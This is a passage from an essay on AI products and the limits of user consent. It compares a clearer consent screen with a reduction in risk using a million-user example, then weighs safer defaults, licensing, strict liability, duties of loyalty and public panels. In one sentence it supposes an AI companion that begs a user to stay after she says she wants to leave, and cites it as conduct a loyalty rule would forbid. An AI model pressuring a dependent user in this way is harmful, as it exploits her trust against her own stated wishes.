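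To see how much difference a better explanation can make, suppose a million people opt in to a mode like Ana's, 1 in 2,000 suffers serious harm, and 30% did not understand the risk. If informed and uninformed users face the same risk, 150 of the 500 people harmed were uninformed.

| What the company does | People harmed | Uninformed people harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 150 |
| Explains the risk better, so that 21% don't understand it | 500 | 105 |
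| Halves the risk | 250 | 75 |
| Does both | 250 | About 53 |

The better explanation is assumed to shrink the uninformed group by 30% without changing how many people opt in or how they use the mode. That reduction is plausible. In the experiment by Emanuel and colleagues, people who read the 14-page form gave about 40% fewer wrong answers than those who read the original, although that figure doesn't show how many fewer people were uninformed.

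Some users might change their minds once they understood the risk. In the same experiment, 18.7% of those who read the 14-page form said they would probably join the trial, compared with 29.1% of those who read the longest form, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the example, 90,000 more people understand the risk. Even if all of them decided against using the mode, it would still harm 455 people.

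Halving the risk improves both measures more than the better explanation does. It leaves fewer uninformed people harmed, even though it informs nobody. To match that result with explanations alone, the company would have to reduce the uninformed share from 30% to 15%.

The explanation is still worth giving. Under the second option, it gives 45 of the people harmed a real chance to refuse, and it may lead some users who understand the risk to take more care. If the safer version removed most of what people liked about the mode, the 700,000 who understood the original risk could fairly object. But if the company can halve the risk with little expense or loss to users, it can't defend its failure to do so by pointing to a clearer consent screen.

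### Matching the protection to the defect

Several other protections do not depend on each user's permission. They address different defects in consent, so one is not simply a stronger version of another.

| Protection | Defect in consent | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Safer defaults | People never noticed that they had a choice | People can switch them off |
| Licensing | People can't judge whether a product is safe or competent | A license can become outdated when the product changes |
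| Strict liability | People accepted losses they did not understand or never agreed to bear | Money comes after the harm, and only if someone can prove the cause |
| Duties of loyalty | The company can exploit a user's trust or dependence | Disloyalty can be hard to detect |
| Public deliberation | The risk falls on people who were never asked | The people who are outvoted still haven't consented |

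Defaults can strongly affect what people choose. In a 2003 experiment, Johnson and Goldstein asked people to imagine they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. When they had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% when they were donors unless they opted out. A safe default therefore protects many users who would keep whatever setting they were given, but it doesn't protect Ana after she switches off her interruptions.

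Licensing would help someone who wants medical advice from a chatbot but can't tell good advice from bad. We don't expect patients to test a surgeon's knowledge before an operation, because a licensing body has already done it. But small companies may be unable to afford the process, and users may have to wait for useful products. Licensing therefore makes more sense for an AI system that prescribes drugs than for one that suggests recipes.

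Strict liability, which the new EU rules impose for defective products, gives a company a financial reason to reduce harm. In the million-user example, suppose each serious harm costs $100,000. A company that had to pay for all 500 would owe $50 million, so it would gain by spending up to $25 million to halve the risk. It would have that incentive even if no user read the terms. Liability works less well when the cause of a harm is uncertain. If only one injured user in ten could prove her case, the company would expect to save only $2.5 million by halving the risk, and might decide not to do it.

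A duty of loyalty would forbid the company from using Ana's trust against her. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed that online companies holding sensitive information about their users should owe them duties similar to those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company's directors also owe duties to its shareholders, who may profit when users spend more time on the product. The objection is strongest if loyalty means always putting the user first. A narrower rule could still forbid the company from offering a companion that begs a user to stay after she has said she wants to leave. The rule would apply even if she had agreed to every feature, which matters because her dependence may have grown since then.

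None of these protections gives outsiders a say in advance. Suppose a company must decide when a user's violent messages justify a call to the police. The rule affects users' privacy and their neighbors' safety, so neither group can agree to it on the other's behalf. A public panel could hear from both and recommend a threshold, which a legislature could adopt or reject. Sen and colleagues describe a standard for medical challenge studies under which researchers should consult the public in proportion to a study's risks and its importance to society. By that standard, a company would not need a panel to change the wording of a break reminder, but it might need one before releasing agents that contact strangers.
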